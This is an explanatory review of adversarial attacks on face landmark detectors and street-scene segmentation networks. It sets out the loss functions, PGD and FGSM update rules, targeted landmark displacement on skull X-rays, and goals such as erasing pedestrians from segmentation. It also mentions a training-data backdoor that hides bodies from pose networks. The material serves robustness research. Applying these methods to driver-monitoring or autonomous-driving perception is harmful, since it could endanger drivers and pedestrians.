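# Adversarial attacks on face landmark detectors and street-scene segmentation models: which attack goals are achievable

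## What do landmark detectors and segmentation networks predict, and what can an attacker aim for?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a neural network's input that makes its output wrong. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. In an example reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), noise too faint for a person to notice changes a classifier's output from "panda" to "gibbon". The attacker alters only the picture, so the network's weights stay the same and it still works normally on every other picture.

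A face landmark detector predicts where certain points lie in a photograph of a face, such as the corners of the eyes. A street-scene segmentation model gives every pixel in a picture of a road a class, such as road, car or person. Both have safety uses. *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (Khabarlak and Koriashkina, 2021) describes several systems that use landmarks to judge whether a driver is tired or distracted, and an automated car can use segmentation to interpret the street ahead. Each output contains many predictions, so it can be wrong in many ways, and an attacker may prefer some errors to others.

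### Points on a face

The common list of landmarks has 68 points. Seventeen run along the edge of the face, and the other 51 mark the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. The list comes from Multi-PIE, a collection of laboratory photographs. Other face collections used their own lists, with 5 to 194 points, which made it nearly impossible to compare detectors fairly. Sagonas, Antonakos and colleagues (2016), in *300 Faces In-The-Wild Challenge*, re-annotated the main collections with the 68 points. The resulting benchmark, 300W, is still in use. The newer WFLW benchmark has 98 points per face and more difficult pictures, with turned heads, heavy make-up and blur.

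Human annotators do not agree exactly on where landmarks are. Sagonas and colleagues had three experts mark 80 frontal faces, and the experts agreed closely at the eyes and mouth and least at the chin, which has no distinctive feature to mark. An attack that shifts a chin point slightly may therefore move it no further than a second annotator would, while the same shift at an eye corner is more clearly an error.

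Detectors arrive at their points in one of two ways. In coordinate regression the network outputs the numbers directly, an x and a y for each landmark, so 136 numbers for 68 points. In heatmap regression it outputs one small map per landmark, a heatmap, which scores how likely the landmark is to lie at each position. Software then takes the position with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}_n = \arg\max_{u} H_n[u]$$

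Here $H_n$ is the heatmap for landmark $n$, and $u$ ranges over its positions. The Hourglass network, a common design, takes a 256 by 256 pixel image and returns a 64 by 64 heatmap for each landmark, or about 279,000 scores for 68 landmarks.

To train such a network, developers need a correct heatmap for every annotated point, and they draw one as a smooth bump centred on the point. *Subpixel Heatmap Regression for Facial Landmark Localization* (2021) gives the usual formula, a two-dimensional Gaussian:

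$$G(i,j) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{(i-\tilde{u})^2+(j-\tilde{v})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The pair $(\tilde{u},\tilde{v})$ is the landmark's position after scaling and rounding to the heatmap's grid, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the bump. Rounding loses some precision. If each cell is four image pixels wide, a landmark at x = 101 falls in cell 25, which maps back to x = 100.

Taking a maximum is not differentiable, so a detector cannot be trained through it. Many detectors instead use soft-argmax, which turns the heatmap into probabilities and returns the average position weighted by them. Yang and Yeh (2025), in *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection*, show a weakness of this method with a one-dimensional example. The heatmap's positions run from 0 to 4, and the true landmark is at 2. A single peak at 2 gives the right answer, but so do two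 equal peaks at 0 and 4, where a plain maximum would return 0 or 4.

An attacker therefore faces a different task with each formula. With a plain maximum, the predicted point stays where it is until another position scores higher and then jumps there, whereas with soft-argmax it moves continuously as the scores change.

The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is the normalised mean error (NME), the average distance between predicted and true landmarks divided by a measure $d$ of face size.

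$$\text{NME} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert y_n-\hat{y}_n\rVert_2}{d}\times 100\%$$

Suppose a detector misses three landmarks by 2, 3 and 4 pixels on a face whose outer eye corners are 100 pixels apart. The average miss is 3 pixels, so the NME is 3%. Current detectors have about this much error. *RCFormer* (November 2026) has an NME of 2.81% on 300W and 3.73% on WFLW.

Papers define $d$ differently. Khabarlak and Koriashkina list the distance between the outer eye corners, the distance between the pupils, and the diagonal of the box around the face. The choice depends on the dataset and sometimes varies within one. If the pupils in the example are 70 pixels apart and the box has a diagonal of 280 pixels, the same three misses give an NME of 4.3% using the pupil distance or 1.1% using the diagonal. An "NME of 10% under attack" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $d$.

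NME can also mislead because it averages over all the points, and this problem matters more here. If an attack moves one of the 68 landmarks on the same face by 34 pixels and leaves the rest exactly right, the average error is half a pixel and the NME is 0.5%, well below what the best detectors achieve on unaltered images. An attacker who needs to move only a few eyelid points can therefore do so with little effect on the NME.

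### A class for every pixel

A segmentation network computes a probability for each class at every pixel, then labels each pixel with its most probable class. For an image of 1024 by 512 pixels and 19 classes, it outputs almost ten million probabilities.

The figure of 19 comes from Cityscapes, the dataset behind most of the attacks on street scenes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*) recorded it from a car with cameras behind the windshield in 50 cities, most in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries. They recorded in spring, summer and fall and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined every object in 5,000 images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The team defined 30 classes and dropped the rare ones from the benchmark, which leaves 19. It published the annotations for 2,975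 training images and 500 validation images and held back those for 1,525 test images. The segmentation method *Semantic Prism* (August 2026) was still tested mainly on Cityscapes.

The usual score is intersection over union, IoU. For one class, it is the number of pixels that the network rightly gives to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class, or that the network gives to it, or both:

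$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

TP counts the true positives, FP the false positives and FN the false negatives. The mean over the classes is the mIoU.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of a person. The network labels all the road pixels correctly but labels five of the person pixels as road. The IoU is 5/(5+0+5) = 50% for person and 90/(90+5+0) = 94.7% for road, so the mIoU is 72.4%. If the network misses the person altogether, the IoU falls to 0% for person and 90% for road, and the mIoU falls to 45%.

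With 19 classes the fall is much smaller. *Reload-Mamba* (2026), a recent segmentation network, has an mIoU of 83.2% on the Cityscapes validation images. Suppose its IoU for persons were 80%. An attack that made every pedestrian vanish and changed nothing else would lower its mIoU by 80/19, or roughly four points (plus a little for the classes that absorb the pixels), and a score of 79% would still look respectable. Cordts and colleagues had a related concern that, for traffic participants, IoU favours objects that cover a large part of the image. A distant pedestrian covers very little. They proposed a second score that gives small objects more weight.

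For the low end of the scale, Cordts and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the image and always returns the most frequent class at each position. It scored about 10%, so an attack that pushes a network down to 10% makes it no better, by this measure, than that baseline.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for the image and $t$ for the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that solves

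$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } i$$

The loss $L$ is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from $t$. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. Papers usually state it on the 0 to 255 scale that computers use to store colours, but some use a scale of 0 to 1, where a budget of 10 becomes 0.039.

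The form of $L$ depends on the network. For segmentation, $t$ is a target map that assigns one class to each pixel, and $L$ is the sum of $-\log p_i$ over all pixels, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class at pixel $i$. For coordinate regression, $L$ can be the sum of the squared distances between the predicted points and the places where the attacker wants them. For a heatmap detector, the attacker can instead redraw the Gaussian bumps at the false positions and minimise the squared difference between these maps and the network's, which is the detector's training loss with false positions in place of the true ones.

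The above describes a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the output matches one the attacker chose. An untargeted attack has no target $t$. It maximises the loss against the correct output $y$ and succeeds if the result is wrong in any way.

The simplest method of finding $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The gradient of the loss, which the attacker computes by backpropagation as in training, gives for every pixel value the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the whole budget at once:

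$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)\ \text{(untargeted)},\qquad x' = x-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),t)\big)\ \text{(targeted)}$$

The hypothesis in the 2014 paper is that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly around a given image. If so, the contributions of the pixels add up, and the loss changes by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at value $i$. A colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels has about 1.6 million values, so the total change in the loss can be large even when the change to each value is invisible.

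The linear picture holds only near the starting image, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In its targeted form the update is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k}-\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),t)\big)\Big)$$

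where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ puts the image back inside the budget. Step by step:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the loss against the target.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Return any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 to that range.
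6. Repeat from step 2.

If a pixel value starts at 120, with $\varepsilon$ = 10 and $\alpha$ = 1, and its gradient is positive, the first iteration lowers it to 119. If the gradient's sign never changes, the value reaches 110 after ten iterations and stays there, because step 5 undoes every further move. If the sign flips earlier because neighbouring pixels have changed, the value rises again. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, applied an update of this form to Cityscapes images with the same step size and a number of iterations that grows with $\varepsilon$, about 12 for $\varepsilon$ = 10.

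Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much stronger adversarial examples than PGD does. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, though, so the result is suggestive at best for a network with millions of outputs.

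### What the attacker can ask for

A classifier with 19 classes has 18 wrong answers to give. A segmentation network with 19 classes can go wrong at any pixel, in any combination, and a landmark can end up anywhere in the image. The attacker can therefore specify which part of the output should change, into what, and what should stay as it was. The goals that researchers have pursued, or that follow directly from the form of the output, are these:

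| Attack goal | Network | What the attacker optimises for |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade everything | Both | No target; the largest possible error everywhere |
| Move chosen points | Landmarks | New positions for some points, current predictions for the rest |
| Push points out of a region | Landmarks | Any position outside a given area |
| Erase a class | Segmentation | Every pixel of the class takes a label from the surroundings |
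| Relabel an object | Segmentation | One object's pixels take another class |
| Add an object | Segmentation | The outline of an object where there is none |
| Move an object | Segmentation | Erase it in one place, add it in another |
| Replace the whole output | Both | A complete output that belongs to some other picture |

*SemanticAdv* (2019), an attack that edits attributes of a face such as its glasses, includes two of these goals as landmark tasks, named "Rotating Eyes" and "Out of Region". Pushing points out of a region falls between an untargeted attack and one with an exact target. The attacker has a specific goal, but many outputs satisfy it, so it should be easier than moving a point to one exact spot.

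To erase a class from a segmentation, an attacker has to choose other labels for its pixels. Fischer and colleagues, who used pedestrians as their example, gave each of these pixels the label of the nearest pixel of another class. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, used the class that the network ranked second at that pixel. Both choices are meant to keep the scene plausible. Chen and colleagues treat removing, adding and moving labels as basic operations that an attacker can combine into others. *The Attack Generator* (2019) adds a variant in which the pedestrian class grows.

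Replacing the whole output makes sense when the camera is fixed. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), the attacker takes the network's output from one moment and makes it the target for every later frame, which could hide an intruder from a surveillance camera. On a moving car, that output would soon stop matching the view, so the paper's alternative is to remove only one class from the current output and keep the rest.

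A larger output seems to make some attack goals harder and others easier. *Landmark Breaker* (2021), an attack meant to obstruct face-swapping software, is based on the view that landmark detectors are harder to disturb than classifiers because the attack must shift many landmarks at once. Chen and colleagues say much the same of segmentation, which has thousands of constraints per image. This view seems right when the attacker wants to remove one pedestrian and leave the rest of the street intact, since each additional pixel adds a condition to meet within the same small budget. It seems wrong when the attacker only wants to cause damage, because additional pixels give more opportunities to do so.

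Attack algorithms can concentrate that budget where it is needed. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) assigns every pixel its own wrong label, and each round of the attack works on the "active" set, the pixels that the network still labels correctly.

An attack on segmentation can also succeed partially, for example by changing the labels on most of a pedestrian but not the feet, whereas a classifier is either fooled or not. Chen and colleagues report two measures of success. The manipulated rate is the share of targeted pixels that changed as planned, and the preserved rate is the share of other pixels that kept their labels. Fischer and colleagues use a similar pair. Neither number means much alone, because an attack that turns the whole image into road erases every pedestrian but preserves almost nothing else.

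### What the attacker must know and control

The update rule above needs the network's gradients. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack, and it requires the attacker to have a copy of the network with all its weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and calls this assumption very strong. It says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. NIST calls everything in between grey-box, such as an attack by someone who knows the architecture but not the weights.

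An attacker without the target network's weights can compute the attack on a different network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Khabarlak and Koriashkina note that adversarial examples often keep their effect on other networks trained on the same or similar data. However, an attack that often causes some error on the target may not often achieve a precise goal, such as placing one landmark at a chosen point.

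Besides knowledge of the network, the attacker needs a way to get the change into the picture. The methods described so far compute fresh noise for each image, so the attacker must see the image, run a dozen or so gradient steps, and then alter the pixels between the camera and the network. A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that works on many images, including ones not used to compute it, so the attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to each frame as it arrives. The attacker still needs access to the camera's signal, and usually needs the weights of some network to compute the pattern.

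An attacker using an adversarial patch doesn't need access to the signal. The patch is a visible pattern covering a small area of the image, and the attacker can print it and place it in front of the camera. The budget $\varepsilon$ no longer applies inside the patch, but the patch is limited in size and has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Physical attacks on faces can also bypass the landmark detector. Khabarlak and Koriashkina describe stickers on the cheeks, or on a medical mask, that stop a face detector from finding the face. Most landmark detectors need the face to be found first, so they then output no landmarks for the attacker to move.

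## How precisely can small pixel changes move predicted landmarks?

The simplest attack on a landmark detector scatters its points without controlling where they land. *Landmark Breaker* does this by adding noise across the picture, which leaves the average point almost the distance between the eyes away from its correct position. Moving chosen points to chosen places is harder. The most detailed test of that goal, also from 2020, used skull X-rays instead of photographs and moved most of the chosen points to within a millimetre of their target positions. Both attacks require access to the detector's weights.

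### Scattering the points

Landmark Breaker attacks detectors that output heatmaps. It tries to make the heatmaps for the altered image as unlike the original ones as possible, and it measures likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two heatmaps of the same shape and 0 for two that do not overlap. The attacker minimises the sum over all landmarks:

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{H_n\cdot H'_n}{\lVert H_n\rVert\,\lVert H'_n\rVert}$$

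Here $H_n$ is the heatmap for landmark $n$ on the original image, and $H'_n$ is the heatmap for the same landmark on the altered image. For example, a heatmap with five positions in a row might have a single peak at the second, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The similarity falls from 1 to 0 whether the peak moves to the fourth position or the fifth. The loss therefore pushes a landmark away from its original position but gives the attacker no control over where it goes.

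The attack then takes small steps as PGD does, except that each step follows a running sum $m$ of the gradients, in which older gradients count for less:

$$m^{k+1}=0.5\,m^{k}+\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1},\qquad x^{k+1}=x^{k}-\alpha\,\text{sign}(m^{k+1})$$

The experiment attacked three heatmap networks trained on WFLW: FAN, built from an Hourglass module; HRNet, which processes the image at several resolutions in parallel; and AVS-SAN, which learns to separate a face image's style from its structure. It used 600 frames from 36 videos of six people in Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity deepfakes. Each attack took 20 steps of size 1, with a budget of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale.

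The table gives the NME as a percentage of the distance between the outer eye corners. The third row shows the largest error caused by noise computed on either of the other two networks. The rows below it show the error that remains after compression when the noise was computed on the network's own weights.

| Condition | FAN | HRNet | AVS-SAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Noise computed on the same network | 87 | 87 | 92 |
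| Noise computed on another network | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Same network, JPEG quality 75 | 77 | 24 | 91 |
| Same network, JPEG quality 50 | 70 | 10 | 89 |
| Same network, MPEG-4 video | 72 | 41 | 90 |
| Same network, MPEG-4 and then H.264 | 60 | 20 | 89 |

Celeb-DF has no landmark annotations, so the experimenters took HRNet's own output on the unaltered frames as the truth. HRNet's error on those frames is therefore zero by definition, and the 3% for FAN and 9% for AVS-SAN measure how far these networks disagree with HRNet. Using HRNet as the reference hardly matters for an error of 87%, but a rise from 3% to 6% is no larger than detectors' usual error on WFLW.

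FGSM, which takes a single large step, had almost no effect. It left the NME at 4% to 10% and damaged the pictures more than the iterative attacks did. The near-linear behaviour thought to make FGSM work on classifiers does not seem to predict its results here. Repeated steps without momentum worked about as well as the full method on uncompressed frames (85%, 88% and 92%) and disturbed the picture less. Momentum helped after compression, raising HRNet's error from 10% to 24% and FAN's from 64% to 77% at JPEG quality 75.

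Changes made with a budget of 15 can be visible. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that locate the joints of the body and showed 36 people the original and altered pictures side by side. From the ratings, they estimate that a viewer would notice a difference in 48% of cases at a budget of 8 and in 78% at a budget of 16. About 10% of viewers found the difference annoying at a budget of 8. Someone looking at a single frame would not have the original for comparison, though.

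### Noise that fits one detector

Noise computed on one network had almost no effect on the other two. Landmark Breaker tested two techniques that help attacks on image classifiers transfer. One randomly resizes and pads the picture at every step so that the noise cannot depend on exact positions, and the other alternates between two attack methods. Neither improved transfer, and both weakened the attack on the original network. With random resizing, the NME fell from 87% to 22% on FAN and to 10% on HRNet.

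The paper's tentative explanation is that a landmark detector outputs a series of points, so shifting a few of them does not change the overall prediction. This can't fully explain the result, because body-pose networks also output a series of points, and Shah and colleagues found that attacks transferred between them. Their attacks used universal perturbations, which Landmark Breaker did not test. With a budget of 16, a pattern computed on one pose network typically left other networks with 60% to 70% of their original accuracy. Patterns did more damage to networks with similar designs. A pattern from an eight-stage Hourglass network left two other Hourglass-based networks with 42% and 47% of their original accuracy, compared with 74% for a network that regresses coordinates.

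When Shah and colleagues magnified these universal patterns, they saw what looked like arms, legs and heads scattered across the image, which could plausibly mislead any network that searches for limbs. The universal noise did as much harm when mirrored. Noise computed for a single image depends much more on exact alignment. It cut a network's accuracy to between 5% and 10% of its original value, but only to between 70% and 75% when mirrored. A universal pattern of eye-like and mouth-like shapes might therefore transfer between face landmark detectors better than Landmark Breaker's noise did.

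The face detector that runs first may also matter, because a different crop of the face shifts and rescales the noise. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) found that attacks on face recognition were strongest when the target system used the same face detector as the attacker and much weaker when it used another. The experiments did not include landmark detectors.

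JPEG compression can also weaken the attack, but how much varies sharply between networks. It discards fine detail, which makes up most of the noise. At quality 50, the attack on HRNet lost almost nine tenths of its effect, while the attack on AVS-SAN kept nearly all of it. The reason is unclear, so neither attackers nor engineers can safely predict whether the noise will survive a compressed video stream.

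Landmark Breaker was designed to protect photographs from face-swapping software. Such software at the time found a face's landmarks, used them to turn and scale the face into a standard position, and passed the aligned face to the network that drew the new one. Scattering the landmarks makes the alignment fail. On a similarity score where 1 means identical pictures, the swapped faces scored 0.67 to 0.69 when the noise was made for the software's landmark detector, and 0.87 to 0.89 when it was made for a different one. This poor transfer is a serious weakness for protection, since a person who posts a protected photograph cannot know which detector a forger will use, and the forger can try several.

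An extended version, *LandmarkBreaker* (2024), makes the noise harder to see by clipping the gradients and masking the face. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) instead attacks the face detector, so that the software finds no face to swap. But *ID-Eraser* (2026) argues that pixel noise often fails to stop current face swappers from carrying over a person's identity, because they rely on networks that encode identity in features which small pixel changes barely affect.

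### Putting chosen points in chosen places

In *Miss the Point*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) pursued the much stricter goal of moving any selection of landmarks to any positions while leaving all the others in place. Their images were cephalometric radiographs, X-rays of the skull that doctors use to plan treatment of the jaw and teeth. Two doctors marked 19 landmarks on each image. The detector was accurate, with a mean error of 1.24 mm on one test set and 1.61 mm on the other.

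For each landmark, this detector outputs a heatmap and two offset maps, which give the horizontal and vertical distances from each nearby pixel to the landmark. Every pixel with a heatmap score of at least 0.6 votes for the position its offsets point to, and the detector picks the position with the most votes. With the chosen width of the heatmap's peak (σ = 40), the voting pixels fill a disc with a radius of about 40 pixels, or roughly 5,000 pixels in all. To move the landmark, an attacker has to suppress this disc and create another one elsewhere, with offsets that point to the new disc's centre.

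The loss has one part for the landmarks to be moved and another for the rest:

$$L=\sum_{t\in T}\alpha_t\,L_t+\sum_{s\in S}\alpha_s\,L_s$$

$T$ is the set of landmarks that the attacker wants to move, and $S$ contains all the others. For a landmark in $T$, the term $L_t$ measures how far the network's maps are from maps drawn at the false position. For a landmark in $S$, the term $L_s$ compares the network's maps with those it produced for the original image. The attacker's loss therefore increases if a landmark in $S$ moves or one in $T$ fails to move.

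The weights $\alpha$ are what distinguishes the method, Adaptive Targeted Iterative FGSM (ATI-FGSM), from ordinary repeated steps. Some landmarks are harder to control than others, and an unweighted sum spends too much effort on those that are nearly in place. ATI-FGSM recalculates each weight at every step:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{L_j}{\text{mean of all the losses}}$$

If three landmarks have losses of 6, 2 and 1, dividing each loss by the mean of 3 gives weights of 2, 0.67 and 0.33. The landmark that is hardest to move therefore counts six times as much as the easiest. Once it moves into place, its loss and weight both fall.

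Yao and colleagues attacked each of the 250 test images twice, for 500 attempts in total. In each attempt, they picked a random number of landmarks and gave each one a random target position within a 500-by-500-pixel square, about 15 cm wide at the scale of the skull. Many of these targets made no anatomical sense, and some sent neighbouring points in opposite directions. The attack ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 8.

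The attack with adaptive weights placed 82.2% of the targeted points within 4 mm of their false positions. The median error was 0.42 mm, or between one and two pixels in the network's input image. Without the adaptive weights, only 72% came within 4 mm.

Of the points that the attack was supposed to leave in place, 92.8% lay within 4 mm of the doctors' marks, compared with 95.9% on unaltered images. Their median error stayed at 1.08 mm.

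The mean error of the targeted points is far worse than the median, at 12.3 mm. The median describes the typical point, which landed almost exactly on target, while the mean also reflects the 17.8% that missed by more than 4 mm. Suppose the hits were off by half a millimetre on average. Then the misses must have been off by

$$\frac{12.3-0.822\times0.5}{0.178}\approx 67\ \text{mm}.$$

After a single step, when hardly any landmarks had moved, the mean distance to the target was 71.6 mm. Most of the landmarks that missed their targets therefore probably stayed near their original positions. This fits the voting step, which makes a predicted point jump just as a plain maximum does. Shah and colleagues saw the same competition in body-joint heatmaps, where targeted attacks often produced two bumps, one at the true joint and one at the target.

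Results at other budgets follow the same pattern:

| Budget ε | Targeted points within 4 mm | Median error (mm) | Mean error (mm) | Other points within 4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 72.2 | 71.1 | 95.4% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 65.1 | 65.0 | 95.1% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 34.1 | 43.3 | 94.3% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 0.5 | 22.7 | 93.1% |
| 8 | 82.2% | 0.42 | 12.3 | 92.8% |
| 16 | 87.3% | 0.42 | 9.0 | 92.9% |
| 32 | 88.2% | 0.42 | 7.9 | 92.1% |

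Repeating the calculation above for budgets from 1 to 32 always gives an average miss between 63 and 72 mm. A larger budget turns more misses into hits but doesn't bring the remaining misses much closer. Between budgets of 2 and 4, the share of hits passes one half and the median drops from 34 mm to half a millimetre. Raising the budget beyond 16 helps little, and more than a tenth of the points still don't move. Extra steps help to a similar degree. At a budget of 8, using 1,000 steps raised the share of hits from 82.2% to 87.3%.

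The team demonstrated the attack by moving all 19 predicted landmarks on one X-ray to spell "MICCAI", the name of a medical imaging conference. This took 3,000 steps and ten minutes on a graphics processor. At that speed, the standard 300-step attack would take about a minute per image, which is practical for a stored X-ray but far too slow for computing new noise for every frame of a live video.

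It is uncertain how much of this carries over to photographs of faces. The radiographs all show a head in much the same position, without the changes in light, expression and angle that a camera in a car would record. Yao and colleagues also attacked only one detector, which has an unusual voting step, and they had its weights. However, its heatmaps resemble those in face landmark detectors, and Landmark Breaker has shown that perturbations of similar size can completely disrupt such heatmaps. A white-box attack can therefore probably place landmarks precisely on faces, but the 0.42 mm accuracy applies only to the skull radiographs. The face tasks in *SemanticAdv*, rotating the eyes and pushing points out of a region, are closer to the driver-camera setting, although that attack edits attributes of the face instead of adding noise.

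### Neighbouring points

Landmarks with close neighbours were the hardest to move accurately. Yao and colleagues compared the attack's mean error on each of the 19 landmarks with that landmark's average distance to its five nearest neighbours, and found that the error was smaller for more isolated landmarks. They regard this coupling between nearby landmarks as the main cause of the misses.

Neighbouring landmarks depend on many of the same pixels. If the attacker wants to move one up and the other down, a change that helps the first may hinder the second, and each pixel can change only by a limited amount. Distant landmarks are easier to move independently because the noise around one has less influence on the other. The evidence that crowded landmarks are harder to move is a correlation over 19 points in one network, so it doesn't separate the effect of closeness from that of other properties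 of crowded regions such as the chin and nose.

Coupling should matter more on a face with 68 landmarks, where six points surround each eye and the upper and lower lids are only a few pixels apart in many pictures. To falsify an eye-closure measure, an attacker would have to change the gap between the lids, which means moving neighbouring points differently. That should be hard, but the movements are also very short. The random targets on the X-rays were mostly several centimetres away, so those results are weak evidence about short movements. Shifting a whole eye in one direction may be easier than changing the gap or reaching random targets, because all the points move together.

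Yao and colleagues suggest that coupling could help a defender. A detector that has learned how points normally lie in relation to one another might resist an attack that pulls them apart, and work on body pose offers some support for this. Among the pose networks that Shah and colleagues attacked, the most robust was DLCM, which explicitly models how joints form limbs and limbs form a body. After ten attack steps at a budget of 8, it kept 21.6% of its accuracy, compared with 15.6% and 18.5% for two plain Hourglass networks. The difference is small, and none of the three would have been usable. A defender can also train a detector on attacked pictures, as Zhu, Li and colleagues did in *Improving Robustness of Facial Landmark Detection by Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

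### Heatmaps against coordinates

Most of what is known about the choice between the two kinds of detector comes from research on body-pose networks. These networks use the same designs as face landmark detectors, including Hourglass and HRNet, but predict joints such as knees and wrists instead of eye corners. The usual score, PCKh, counts a predicted joint as correct if it lies within half a head's size of its true position.

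Shah and colleagues compared heatmap and coordinate outputs on the same underlying network, ResNet. After ten untargeted attack steps at a budget of 8, the heatmap version kept 17.3% of its original accuracy and the coordinate version kept 6.8%. The coordinate version did worse even though only it had been pretrained on a large general image collection. With the same pretraining, the heatmap version was almost as robust as DLCM.

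One reason they suggest is that a coordinate network's loss is nearly the same as the error the attacker wants to increase, so every step that raises the loss pushes the predicted joints further from their correct positions. A heatmap network's loss measures the difference between two maps, which is less closely related to the distance between their peaks. A coordinate network can also output any numbers, including positions outside the image, which a heatmap can't represent. Under attack, the coordinate network produced impossible bodies.

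Using heatmaps mostly delays a successful attack rather than preventing it. When attacks ran for 100 steps instead of ten, every network lost more than 95% of its accuracy. A later survey, *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023), also describes heatmap networks as more robust, but it relies only on these same experiments.

If the result holds for faces, it is a problem for driver monitoring. In the survey by Khabarlak and Koriashkina, the fastest landmark detectors regress coordinates directly. The quickest takes 1.2 milliseconds per face on a graphics processor, compared with 4.0 for the quickest heatmap detector. Many driver-monitoring projects run on a phone or a small low-power computer, where speed matters, and cheaper hardware strengthens the case for direct regression, even though that type of network resisted attack less well.

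Attacks can also move predicted body joints close to chosen positions. For each picture, Shah and colleagues chose a target pose from another picture, with every joint far from its original position. After 100 steps at a budget of 8, about 90% of the joints were within half a head's size of the target, a much looser tolerance than 4 mm on a skull. After only 20 steps, the hips were in place 82% of the time, but the wrists and head were in place only about half the time.

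The head and neck were also the hardest joints to move in untargeted attacks, and the hips, knees and ankles were the easiest. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the training pictures, which nearly always show the head in the same part of the frame but show limbs all over it. Landmark Breaker's results show no sign of similar protection for face landmarks at a budget of 15, even though landmarks in a tightly cropped face hardly vary in position and should, by that reasoning, also be hard to move.

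Other attacks restrict where the noise goes. *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* changes only part of the picture and can still make a pose network return wrong joints or none. *Adversarial learning for coordinate regression through k-layer penetrating representation* selects a very small set of pixels by tracing which ones influence the network's internal features, and applies this to 2D and 3D body pose.

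### Attacks without the network's weights

Recent work has turned to attackers who can only query the system. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, add strong random noise to a video frame, then search for a weaker pattern that still disturbs the predicted pose. In each of 15 rounds, they try 30 random variations and keep the one that moves the joints furthest. They start each new frame from the pattern found for the previous one. The search can still take up to 902 queries per frame, or about 27,000 for one second of video at 30 frames per second.

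Small pixel changes have a modest effect on predicted landmarks. Mroczek and Kepski measure accuracy by object keypoint similarity, which is 1 when all joints are in the right place and approaches 0 as they move away. With pixel changes limited to 10, an attack lowered a ResNet-50 pose network's score from 0.736 to 0.605. Random noise with the same limit and the same number of queries lowered it to 0.692, about a third of the drop the attack caused.

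Much of the rest came from the person detector, which draws a box around each body and supplies the input to ResNet-50. Under attack, this detector lost people about 16 times per video instead of five. When the experimenters supplied correct boxes, the fall in similarity shrank from 0.132 to 0.041 for ResNet-50 and from 0.149 to 0.071 for a second network, MobileNetV2. The pose networks were thus fairly resistant to an attacker without their weights. Face landmark systems usually have the same two stages, so an attacker who can only send queries might also find the face detector easier to attack than the landmark network.

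Mroczek and Kepski's attack has no target pose. It only pushes joints away from the network's original predictions, as Landmark Breaker does with landmarks. The attacks that achieved precise placements on skulls and bodies all relied on gradients from the network under attack.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also get an exact result. *Invisibility Cloak* (2024) plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that the network learns from poisoned training examples and follows only when a certain trigger appears in the picture. The trigger makes the network place all of a person's joints in one tiny region, so the body effectively disappears from the output. The method has separate variants for coordinate regression and heatmaps.

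## Can added noise erase pedestrians or replace the whole segmented scene?

Researchers achieved both goals on digital images in 2017. An attacker who has a segmentation network's weights can compute faint noise that makes the network label pedestrians as road or sidewalk, or output the segmentation map of a different street. One fixed noise pattern can also do this to images the attacker has never seen, though less cleanly. Noise that produces a chosen result on one network may only disrupt another network's output, without producing that result.

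### Noise computed for each picture

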